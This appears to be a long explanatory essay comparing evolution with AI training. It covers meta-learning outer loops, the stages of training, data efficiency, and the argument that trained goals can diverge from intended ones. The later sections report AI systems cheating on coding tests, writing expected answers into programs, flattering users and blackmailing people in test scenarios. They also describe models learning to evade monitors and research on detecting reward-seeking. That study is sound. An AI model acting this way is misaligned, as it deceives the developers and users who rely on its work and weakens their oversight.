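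### Why the outer loop is expensive

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose using an outer loop to design a complete autonomous learner. The loop would set the starting state of the parts that learn by watching and by acting, as well as a controller that controls when each is used. The controller would stay fixed during the learner's life. They have not built this system. One of the main obstacles is the amount of computation required. For the outer loop, "a whole life cycle is just one data point", so it might need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points.

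Suppose each life lasts a million steps and the outer loop needs a million lives. That makes 10¹² steps, which a thousand simulators, each running at 10,000 steps per second, could complete in 28 hours. If a more capable learner needs 100 million steps to mature, the same search takes 116 days. One life may also be a poor guide to fitness, because the learner could have been lucky with its environment. Testing every candidate in ten environments would extend the search to more than three years.

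DiscoRL uses surprisingly few agent lifetimes. Gaspard reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34.2 billion steps, with each agent living for 20 to 200 million steps. That is enough for only about 171 of the longest lifetimes or 1,710 of the shortest. The outer loop can work with so few because it improves the rule while the agents are still learning, and because each update indicates how to change every weight in the meta-network. A likely drawback is that the rule gets little credit for changes that help an agent only much later in its life.

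Even with this shortcut, the search for Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Passing gradients through an agent's learning also takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store or recalculate the intermediate steps.

MAML and RL² limit computation by using very short lives. MAML's inner loop can be a single gradient step, and the longest slot-machine problems for RL² lasted 500 pulls. Both methods show that an outer loop can produce fast learners, but they provide little evidence about how to design a learner that keeps improving for years. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable. This could help the outer loop find a workable learner, but the search would eventually still require the computation to run long lives.

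### Nested Learning and different speeds of change

Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and their colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning* that ordinary machine-learning systems already contain several nested learning problems. They classify the parts of a system by how often each part changes. They treat a network's architecture and its optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, as the same kind of thing working at different levels.

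For example, an optimiser with momentum follows two rules at each step:

m ← βm + g

w ← w − ηm

Here w is a weight, g is the current gradient, η is the step size and m is a running record of past gradients. If β is 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago has 35% as much influence as the current one. On this view, updating m is a small learning problem in which the optimiser compresses past gradients into a single number, and updating w is a second problem that depends on the first.

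The same approach suggests a weakness in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their attention layers respond immediately to new text, but most of their stored knowledge does not change after training. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. Their model, Hope, has memory components that update at different speeds, so a slow component may still hold information that a fast one has lost. The researchers report promising results in learning new material and handling long texts.

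Hope gives some support to the practical idea of updating at several speeds. The broader theory mainly redescribes existing methods, much as Frank's use of the Price equation does. It also uses "nested" more loosely than the evolutionary comparison does, because the momentum record doesn't belong to a learner that lives, receives a fitness score and starts again, and engineers usually choose β themselves.

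### A test of nativism and empiricism

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of the mind is innate, with nativists emphasising inborn knowledge and structure and empiricists emphasising general-purpose learning from experience. The success of neural networks can seem to favour empiricism. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, objects that engineers usually assume empiricism from the start by giving the network random weights and a general learning algorithm. He proposes letting simulated evolution choose both the starting weights and the algorithm.

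Grimmer first shows that, under certain assumptions, evolution behaves like a noisy form of gradient ascent. If φ is the average genotype of a lineage, its next value is

φ + σ²∇log F(φ) + noise

where F is fitness and σ² is the genetic variance. The variance acts as the step size, as it does in Frank's version of the Price equation. The derivation applies to asexual organisms whose genotypes vary only slightly around the average.

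He then imagines young birds that must learn to recognise predators. Each mistake has a probability ε of killing the bird. If fₙ is the probability of a mistake at the nth encounter, the logarithm of the bird's chance of surviving childhood is

log F = Σₙ log(1 − εfₙ)

Suppose ε is 2%, and two birds eventually become equally good at recognising predators. If one makes 40 mistakes while learning and the other makes 10, their chances of survival are 45% and 82%. Mayley made the same distinction between scoring a learner throughout its life and scoring only the final result. The original MAML scores the result after learning, but a later version, MAML++, adds up performance during learning, as Grimmer's formula does.

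A lineage can reduce these mistakes by evolving better starting weights, perhaps with an inborn ability to separate an animal from its background, or by evolving a better learning algorithm. Grimmer's equation for the change in φ has a separate term for each. If every generation faces different predators, inborn knowledge of a particular predator is of little use, but a general ability to see edges could still help. The simulation could therefore favour a mixture of innate structure and learning.

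So far this is a mathematical proposal, and no experiment has shown which strategy would win. The way researchers set up the test could also bias it. An artificial genome that listed every starting weight would favour nativism, because it would store innate knowledge much more easily than a real genome does. The derivation also leaves out genetic drift. A fairer test would simulate a finite population and give it a small genome that generates the network's wiring, like the one Shuvaev and colleagues used.

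## Which stage of AI training corresponds to evolution

Engineers design systems like MAML and DiscoRL with explicit outer and inner loops, but the training of an ordinary language model isn't divided this way. Engineers write the model's code, pretraining adjusts its weights until it predicts text well, and reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights to make successful attempts at tasks more likely. People then use the model, usually with its weights frozen. Researchers disagree about which of these steps corresponds to evolution, and their answers affect what they infer from human history about the goals of AI systems and the speed of AI progress.

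### Three ways to match the loops

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* treats training as evolution and in-context learning as learning within a lifetime. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, and a trained model can do the same when these are in its input. Training the same skill into the weights takes a large dataset. Further training on one skill can also ruin another, which Buckman compares to the way a species can lose old adaptations as it evolves new ones.

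In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can), Steven Byrnes compares the training run to learning within a lifetime. He compares the code that engineers write to the genome, the engineers to evolution, and the trained model to an adult's thinking.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also compares training with a lifetime. On this view, the closest thing to evolution in AI is the search for better architectures and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Evolution then adjusts the genome slightly, and what the brain learned is lost at death. AI developers don't train millions of learners for billions of steps each and then delete them all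 to make one small change to the design.

A third group thinks that training does both jobs. Zador suggests that "supervised learning", which trains a network on examples labelled with the right answers, could just as accurately (or inaccurately) be called "supervised evolution". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly called pretraining "crappy evolution" in the October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away*. He sees it as a practical way to reach a starting point with enough built-in knowledge for reinforcement learning to work.

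The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both, giving models facts and the circuits that allow in-context learning. He would like to remove many of the facts because he thinks models rely on them too much. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that pretraining "tries to play the role of both" evolution and a person's early years, but has no real human counterpart.

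| | Animals | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Training as both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes slowly, synapses quickly | Weights slowly, the network's activity quickly | Code and settings slowly, weights quickly | Weights throughout |
| What passes on | At most 0.75 GB of DNA | All the weights, often over 100 GB | Code and settings | All the weights, from each stage to the next |
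| How often the outer loop corrects the inner one | Once per generation | After each batch of text or attempts | About once per training run | No separate inner loop |
| Does the learner restart? | Yes, at birth | The context empties but the weights remain | Usually, from random weights | Not between stages |
| Who chooses the objective? | Nobody, though selection shapes innate rewards | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers |

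As Buckman acknowledges, the biggest difficulty for his mapping is the amount of information passed on. Zador similarly notes that engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task typically copy all or most of its connections, whereas an animal inherits only what its genome can hold.

### One model from pretraining to a long task

The three mappings are easier to judge on a specific model, such as Meta's Llama 3, which is older but went through broadly the same stages as present-day language models. Its 70-billion-weight version trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At two bytes per weight, the finished model takes up 140 GB.

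Pretraining resembles evolution in one important way, since it starts with random weights and ends with a network that can learn from its input. But it also stores facts about chemistry and the plots of novels, and no genome contains those. They are more like what a person learns from a lifetime of reading, though nobody could read 15 trillion tokens. Zador's mapping avoids both problems but predicts less, because if pretraining can resemble either evolution or learning, we can't use the comparison to predict which features of each to expect.

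In reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. As Sutskever explains, the simplest method then grades the solution and uses that one score to adjust the probability of every step. This is close to natural selection, where each life yields one number. Each attempt starts with the same weights, and what the model worked out during the attempt is lost, apart from its small effect on the weights.

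But the weights also keep most of what they gained in pretraining, just as an adult who learns a trade keeps most of what they already knew. On Byrnes's mapping, the engineers' reward function corresponds to the innate drives that selection shaped. The resemblance to a human learner is weaker in another way, because people rarely wait for a single final score. A teenager learning to drive senses immediately when a turn has gone badly. Sutskever attributes this to a value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going, and suggests that evolution built part of it into our emotions.

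Suppose a user asks the finished model to fix a bug in a large program. The model reads files, tries a fix, and abandons it when a test fails. Its weights don't change, so everything it has learned about this program is in its context, the text it is currently working from. Buckman's mapping fits this stage best, because the model adapts quickly to one situation and then loses what it learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this weakness "long-term memory loss".

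In Byrnes's mapping, the model is now equivalent to an adult whose brain has stopped changing, a condition he compares to amnesia. The comparison fits an agent that starts a new session without notes from the last one, but it fits poorly while the agent is in the middle of a task.

By Patel's figures, training Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token, while the model's working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token of context, 35 million times as much. A task of 100,000 tokens would therefore build up 32 GB, nearly a quarter of the size of the weights. The size of the working memory exaggerates how much the model learns from its context, because a token from Llama 3's vocabulary can carry only about 17 bits. The network computes the rest from that token and the ones before it. Karpathy compares what a model knows from training to a hazy recollection of something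 read a year ago, and what is in its context to working memory.

Byrnes's argument was partly a forecast, made when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. He expected people to design the learning algorithm of any future AGI, because learning algorithms rest on simple principles but take a long time to run. If testing each candidate takes months, an automated search gets only dozens of bits of feedback, too few to find a new algorithm. He recognised GPT-3 as a partial exception, since training had given it knowledge and some ability to work things out, but he doubted that this ability could keep expanding its knowledge without further training.

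One of his reasons was that rewarding a model for knowledge during training weakens the incentive to learn, because a model that already knows what is in a textbook gains nothing by learning to read it. The forecast looks weaker now because models learn far more within a task than GPT-3 could, and automated searches have found learning rules that rival hand-designed ones, at least in games.

### Whether people learn from less data

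By raw word count, humans learn language from far less data than AI models do. Children hear at most about 30–40 million words by age three, according to psychologist Michael Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). For age 13, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million words, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a range of 100 million to a billion. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11.5 trillion words, which is between 11,500 and 115,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard.

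But Llama 3 has learned more than any 13-year-old, so it is fairer to compare how much data each needs to learn a particular skill. One common test, BLiMP, presents pairs of similar sentences and checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-160m, a small model, scored 74% after training on about 230 billion words. Guessing would score 50%.

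Models can reach that score with much less text. One track of the BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to 100 million words, as its organisers, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports BLiMP scores of 74–78% for four models trained under this limit. These models matched Pythia-160m with about 1/2,300 of the words, although they went through the text ten times and the two studies may have run the test slightly differently.

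The same four models scored only 52–55% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would again score 50%. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on what individual children had heard. More of this speech improved the models' grammar at an acceptable rate, but it helped less with meaning and world knowledge than synthetic training text did. Children learn much of what they know about the world by looking at and handling things, so a word count understates how much data they learn from.

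Developers can also get more out of limited text by using more computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined several methods, including ensembling, which pools the predictions of separately trained models. At 200 million tokens, the combination needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. A tenfold reduction in data would lower the largest ratio above from 115,000 to 11,500, if it held at that scale.

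Using vocabulary records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, Michael Frank found that word learning speeds up much more in children than in language models. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every word heard counted equally throughout childhood, κ would be 1, but his estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. Between 20 and 22 months, the odds would rise by 10% with κ at 1, but they rise 2.7-fold with κ at 10.6. Language models trained on 24 million words of speech to children had values around 1.

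Some of the acceleration could come from the brain maturing, and some from children using the language they already know to work out new words. Improvements in speaking could also contribute, because the records are parents' reports of what their children say. On Buckman's mapping, this comparison is between a child's inner loop and a model's outer loop, and the child's learning should instead be compared with in-context learning. The difference would remain, because in-context learning typically appears only after a model has trained on far more data than a child receives.

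### Counting what evolution contributed

A child starts with what natural selection has already built. If all the lives that selection has drawn on count as training data, humans have used far more data than any model.

The difficulty is that almost none of this experience reaches the child. What does has to fit in the genome, and selection visibly maintains only about 83 megabytes of human DNA, or 6.6 × 10⁸ bits. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes for the whole genome is four times too high.)

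We can see how much this limits the defence by considering an ideal learner that has unlimited computing time but does not know the right genome. It weights every possible sequence of 6.6 × 10⁸ bits by how well that sequence has predicted the text so far. Its total prediction error can exceed that of a learner born with the right sequence by at most 6.6 × 10⁸ bits, which is less than 0.0001 bits per word over 11.5 trillion words. For such a learner, the contents of the genome could not be worth trillions of words of text.

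Real training is far from ideal, and gradient descent may never find even a short rule. Evolution could therefore still explain much of the human advantage, but more plausibly by supplying a good way of learning than a large store of facts. Patel's description of evolution fits this better than Karpathy's "crappy evolution".

Sutskever thinks evolution's contribution depends on the skill. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may have inherited abilities that help a great deal with driving a car. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us in the same way. Since people reliably learn these too, he concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning than AI models. Good teaching could explain part of this advantage, though, because people have spent centuries finding ways to explain mathematics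 that suit human learners.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, tried to give a network expectations that might help it learn any language, without teaching it one. They generated each training sequence with a new random program, in which 8 to 32 connected nodes repeatedly update one another and produce one byte (one of 256 symbols) at each step. The sequences share some statistical features of real text, such as a few very common symbols and long-range patterns. They trained a network with about 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of these sequences. The network never saw the same artificial language twice, so it could improve only by learning to work out each new one. This avoids the conflict that Byrnes described, because there was no fixed content to memorise.

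The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in six languages. Random guessing requires eight bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the network needed only 0.9 to 2.4 bits, depending on the language, although it had seen no real text in training. This is good evidence that an outer loop can produce a language learner without putting any language into it. At two bytes each, the weights would take up about 590 megabytes, which is less than the capacity of the human genome but seven times the part that shows signs of being maintained by selection.

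The network achieved far less than a child does. A million bytes is only about 200,000 English words, and the network predicted Wikipedia less well than modern language models do. Predicting bytes also doesn't show that it understood anything. Real languages influenced the experiment somewhat too, because the researchers chose the settings of their random programs by how well the trained network transferred to real text.

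### How a frozen network can learn

Buckman's mapping holds only if some of what a model does while its weights stay fixed counts as learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) connects in-context learning with several known procedures, including gradient descent and Bayesian prediction.

A small example shows how a network's activity could carry out gradient descent. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to complete a third pair that starts with 3. It needs a slope w for which y = wx. Each step of gradient descent changes the slope by

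η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the examples. With η at 0.1 and w starting at 0, the slope becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The predictions for the third pair are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, on their way to the correct answer of 6.

After the first step, the prediction for a new x is η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ x). This weights each earlier answer by how well its xᵢ matches the new x, then adds up the results. A transformer's attention layers combine information from earlier tokens in a very similar way, so each layer could perform one step. Karpathy described research that set a network's weights by hand to do this and found signs of a similar process in networks trained on such problems. He thought language models might run a small gradient descent loop internally, but added that nobody knows.

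Hill and colleagues (2026) regard the question as unsettled, even for simple problems like this one, in *The Illusion of Replacement*. Some researchers think transformers carry out gradient descent or a Bayesian calculation, while others think they pick up the structure of the examples without running either algorithm. Studies of earlier models found that they did arithmetic with a collection of memorised tricks, and that they did worse on school maths problems when superficial details were changed. These findings are evidence against a general algorithm for arithmetic, but a model without one could still perform regression in its attention layers.

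Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network shows more clearly what in-context learning can do, because it had no real data to memorise. It learned to predict the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a string of two symbols that looks random to any method based on how often pairs of symbols occur together. Its loss fell from 1 bit per symbol, the level of random guessing, to 0.04. The network also learned to count upwards. By the time the count reached three digits, its predictions were exact when only the last digit changed, but they were exact for steps that carry across several nines, such as 12,999 to 13,000, only at five digits. It made no progress on the binary digits of π.

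Yet the network was unreliable at identifying the larger of two three-digit numbers. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. The network was clearly learning from its context, but the method it found was approximate, while simply comparing the digits from left to right would always give the right answer.

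### Learning after release

All three mappings become harder to apply if a model's weights keep changing while people use it, as in continual learning. Sutskever imagines releasing an AI like a very able 15-year-old, which would know little at first and learn its jobs by doing them. Patel adds that many copies could learn different jobs and then combine what they learned into a single model.

Byrnes thinks human intelligence works because people learn continually. A person's learning algorithm never switches off, so understanding a new problem and learning from it are the same process, and he considered this the most plausible path to AGI. Continual learning in AI would therefore make his mapping fit better. Buckman's mapping would no longer separate evolution from lifetime learning, because the same weights would hold both what the model inherited and what it had learned since. Patel's combined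 model has no parallel in animals, since parents cannot write what they have learned into their genes, let alone merge it with what their neighbours have learned.

Developers may be able to imitate some of this without changing the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, relays the argument that a model could in theory keep everything in its context. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, the 100 million words of a childhood would need about 42 terabytes of working memory, so a practical version would have to compress or select what it keeps. An agent can also write notes to a file for later copies to read. This is more like culture, in which one generation leaves books for the next, than like genes or synapses.

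### A test for comparisons with evolution

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind an event in human evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we can infer nothing about AI from the event. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this rule would exclude most arguments from similar past cases. The objection has some force when nobody knows what caused the past event, because a general resemblance may then be the best guide available, but much less when we know the cause and can check directly whether AI development shares it.

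Anyone who draws a conclusion about AI from evolution should therefore be able to identify the shared mechanism that supports it. For example, an animal's early mistakes affect its fitness as well as its mature performance, so natural selection favours animals that are competent from the start. Pretraining shares this mechanism because it scores a model's predictions throughout each document, including the opening lines. This would lead us to expect, correctly, that a pretrained model starts a new document with useful knowledge. The same inference fails for the original version of MAML, which scores a model only after it has learned each task.

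The genomic bottleneck fails this test. Evolution left people with little innate knowledge of particular facts because a genome has little room for them and no way of receiving them from the brain. Pretraining writes directly to every weight, and Llama 3 has room for 140 GB, so treating pretraining as evolution is a poor reason to expect it to produce a general learner that knows few facts.

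## Whether human evolution shows that trained goals go astray

Human evolution is also the usual example in an argument about what trained AI systems will want. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception. A system that engineers train to be helpful might similarly end up pursuing something else, a problem AI researchers call inner misalignment. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

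1. Natural selection favoured genes that increased reproductive success.
2. It produced human minds that want other things, such as sex and sweet food.
3. New technology, especially contraception, separated those wants from reproduction.
4. AI training also selects systems by how they behave.
5. Trained systems may therefore hold goals that their developers did not intend, and the difference may appear only when circumstances change.

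### From a research paper to a popular book

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gave the argument its modern form. It considers what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal might be only a proxy that correlated with the training objective during training. Proxies can be easier to use than the objective itself. A child who stubs a toe feels pain at once, but working out how the injury will affect how many descendants the child has would take a great deal of calculation.

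The paper treated inner misalignment as a risk to investigate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argue that nobody could have predicted ice cream from the fact that natural selection favours reproduction, and that the goals of advanced AI will be just as surprising. They expect its preferences to be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it.

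### What natural selection was selecting for

Some critics reject the premise that selection targeted reproductive success. Dark peppered moths spread when soot blackened English cities and made them harder for birds to see, and pale moths spread again when the air cleared. On this view, selection favoured dark colouring and later pale colouring, and fitness only measures how strongly it did so. Selection likewise favoured people who found mates, ate well and looked after their children, and people still do these things.

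*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes a similar point about cattle. A farmer breeds cows for milk. It would be odd to say the farmer is breeding them for fitness, even though the best milkers leave the most calves.

Defenders reply that in both periods, the colour that spread among the moths was the one that helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, when a program learns a game by playing against improving opponents, a trick that wins early in training may lose later, but the program's objective is still to win.

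Both descriptions fit the facts, and the choice between them matters less for AI than it seems. Suppose a developer wants working software and rewards a model for code that passes a set of tests. If the model learns to pursue exactly what training rewarded, it will try to pass the tests even in ways that don't produce working software. Describing selection in terms of particular traits makes humans look more faithful to their training, but it doesn't close the gap between what a developer rewards and what the developer wants.

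### Why people don't want fitness itself

For most of history nobody had a concept of genes. Singh and colleagues also showed, using simulated agents that got thirsty, that rewarding more immediate goals can produce more offspring than rewarding fitness. So it is unsurprising that selection produced minds that want things other than fitness.

Critics object that the contraception example makes human wants look too narrow. Babies die without years of care, so sex alone was never enough to leave descendants. People also want children for their own sake and enjoy looking after them. This is fair, but someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would behave quite differently from most parents. Men would compete for places at sperm banks, and few people would adopt. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* adds that if people could move their minds to a different medium, they would have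 little reason to keep their DNA.

Unlike our ancestors, a language model can represent the objective it is trained on, because its training data describes that kind of training. This could help developers, who can describe what they want using concepts the model already has. But it also makes it possible for a model to aim at being selected, a goal that natural selection could hardly have given people.

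Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why training might favour a system that wants reward. Reward is a simple goal, and a system that wants it needs no extra reasoning to score well in training. A system that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would first have to work out that scoring well now might help it make paperclips later. If this is right, some AI systems could end up with goals that are closer to their training signal than people's goals are to fitness, but still not the goals their developers intended.

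### Contraception as a change of environment

Human wants have probably changed little since contraception became available, so it probably doesn't mark the point at which human goals turned against evolution. People still enjoy sex, and many still want children, but acting on these wants now results in fewer children.

Critics point out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 141 births, of which 54 (38%) ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can help with the work. On this account, modern people weigh children against other things, as people always have, but wealth has changed the balance.

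But giving up one baby can increase the number of children who survive, if it leaves enough food and care for the others. By contrast, a couple in a rich country who decide against a second child could usually have raised both. So the long history of family planning shows that the wants behind it are old and flexible, but not that they still lead to as many descendants as possible.

A similar failure occurred in a video game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept the same goal and ran past it.

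People also disagree about whether humans count as a failure by evolution's measure. There are more than eight billion of us, far more than of any other ape. But natural selection favours variants that leave more copies than their rivals, not large populations as such, and most people reproduce much less than they could. The argument about AI depends only on this gap between actual and possible reproduction.

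Selection has also not finished adapting humans to contraception. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene variant that gives them 10% more surviving children. The odds of carrying it would grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it would reach half the population in about 48 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three generations. Human behaviour today therefore shows what happens before the outer loop has had time to respond to a new environment.

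### How much one species can show

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* says humans are our only example of an outer loop producing general intelligence. If so, the example deserves attention, but one case is weak evidence of how often trained goals go astray.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how little evidence one case provides. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n failures in n independent cases, the chance of failure in the next case is (n + 1)/(n + 2). One failure in one case gives a chance of two-thirds, and it would take 18 failures in a row to reach 95%. Even these figures are generous, because the rule assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the previous ones, which critics of the comparison deny.

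Evidence from other animals, such as the goslings that followed Lorenz, strengthens the more modest claim that selection often works through proxies. But goslings do not plan how to satisfy their wants in a new environment, so their behaviour is little evidence of what a very capable planner would do.

The human case is also weaker evidence that trained goals are unpredictable than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The optimist in the dialogue thinks that aliens watching early humans could have guessed that civilised humans would care about "sex and sugar and fun". An observer would have struggled to predict ice cream, but could have predicted a liking for sugar and fat from what early humans chose to eat. A similar prediction about an AI would be useful to its developers, even if it missed the details.

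### Control over weights, data and retraining

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the premise that AI training resembles natural selection. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for training AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate, but that does not affect whether their argument is sound.

They accept that goals are hard to predict when a process shapes behaviour only indirectly, as natural selection does through the genome. But gradient descent adjusts the network directly, so, like Byrnes and Pope, they compare it to learning within a lifetime. In their example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

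However, one child might come to believe that charging interest is wrong, while another learns to say whatever earns approval. Nobody can tell them apart as long as they live in the same town. Similarly, if two goals would lead a network to the same output on every training example, they produce the same error, so the error alone can't determine which one gradient descent produces. The outcome must depend on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others.

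Developers can reduce this ambiguity by choosing the training data. In the coin game, they could put the coin in a different place in each level, so that running to the right would stop working. How much this helps depends on how often the two goals lead to different behaviour. A training run of 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include some of these cases if they occur once per thousand attempts, but there is a 90% chance that it will include none if they occur once per million. Some cases are very hard to include at all, such as one in which the system really could escape human control.

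The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that training data constrain an AI system much more tightly than fitness constrained our ancestors. Pretraining corrects a model on every token, so it has billions of chances to rule out odd solutions. Reinforcement learning then makes only modest changes, often with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. But developers have since come to use considerably more reinforcement learning, which often gives a single score for a long series of steps. The optimist's argument weakens as more of a model's abilities come from such scores.

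Developers can also inspect a model and train it again, but if they penalise the cheating that a monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confined what a model learned from attempts flagged as cheating to a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters after training. This could also remove forms of cheating that the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the task. Natural selection has no comparable method, though Hu, Ward and colleagues have tested theirs only on small models with simple monitors.

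### Whether friendly behaviour is evidence

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence from real AI systems. The book's online supplement lists cases such as models that blackmail people in test scenarios, cheat on coding tasks or flatter users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human faults, so they are hardly evidence of alien drives. Millions of people also use AI every day in situations that training never covered, and the systems rarely show any sign of plotting against them.

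Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these models to seem friendly, so their friendly manner is little evidence of their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

The cookie comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. We trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about people in general, and the disagreement is about whether similar knowledge applies to AI systems. But the complaint about evidence is reasonable. If good behaviour can never count against a theory of hidden goals, its supporters need another way to test it.

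Whether the faults on the list are human or alien also matters less than either side implies. No developer wanted a coding model to cheat, whether or not cheating is a human fault. Barnett and colleagues themselves list flattery and gaming the reward among the more plausible future risks, because both already happen.

### Selective breeding as a rival comparison

In 2026, critics of the book proposed another comparison, between AI training and animal breeding. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as a developer decides what to reward and which data to use. People turned wolves into dogs this way, and most dogs are friendly to people. Judging dogs by how well they maximise their fitness in general would miss what breeders were trying to achieve.

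Selective breeding resembles AI training in that someone chooses the target. Nobody chooses the target of natural selection, and people cannot choose which experiences their brains find rewarding. AI developers choose the reward and can also adjust the network directly. Breeders, by contrast, have to wait for useful variation to appear, and none could produce an animal that speaks fluent English, whereas gradient descent produces fluent models from random weights.

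But selective breeding can also go wrong. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions insects that researchers selected for small populations. The insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. In another case, selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer eggs.

Invented numbers can illustrate the problem with the hens. Suppose four calm hens in one coop lay 240 eggs a year each, 960 in total. In another coop, a bully lays 250 but reduces each of its three neighbours to 200, for a total of 850. A breeder who compares individual hens will pick the bully because it lays the most, but comparing whole coops avoids this.

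These cases support the optimist's view that careful developers can often find out what went wrong and change what they score. They are less reassuring about systems more capable than their developers. Breeders have always been able to remove a dangerous dog, so the history of dogs can't show how friendly a dog would remain if nobody could control it.

### The weak conclusion and the strong one

Human evolution is good evidence for the weak conclusion that selecting a system for some result need not make the system want that result. One clear example is enough to show that this can happen. The argument needs only the first two premises, about what selection favoured and what people want, and the fact that evolution and AI training both act on behaviour, when different goals can produce the same behaviour. Contraception makes it easy to see that what people want differs from what selection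 favoured, but the conclusion would hold without it.

The strong conclusion, that training will almost never instil the intended goal, requires three further assumptions. First, the learned goals would have to differ widely from the intended ones in new environments. Second, AI training would have to control goals as poorly as natural selection does, and this is where the differences between genomes and weights matter most. Third, developers would have to fail to notice and correct the problem in time, which depends partly on whether abilities arrive suddenly.

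The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues for the strong conclusion by counting possible goals. If a good future requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, only about one possible set of goals in 10³⁰ will do. But training does not choose goals at random. Llama 3's training stored roughly 10¹² bits in its weights, far more than the 100 required. It is still an open question whether any of those bits specify the right goals, and we can't settle it by counting possible goals.

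### Testing whether a model seeks reward

AI systems now also provide evidence. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. This shows that a model can score well without doing what its developers intended, but it doesn't show whether the model is aiming at the score or has just picked up bad habits.

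Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to test for reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore needed to change the model's beliefs about the grader, and to make what the grader rewards conflict with what someone else wants.

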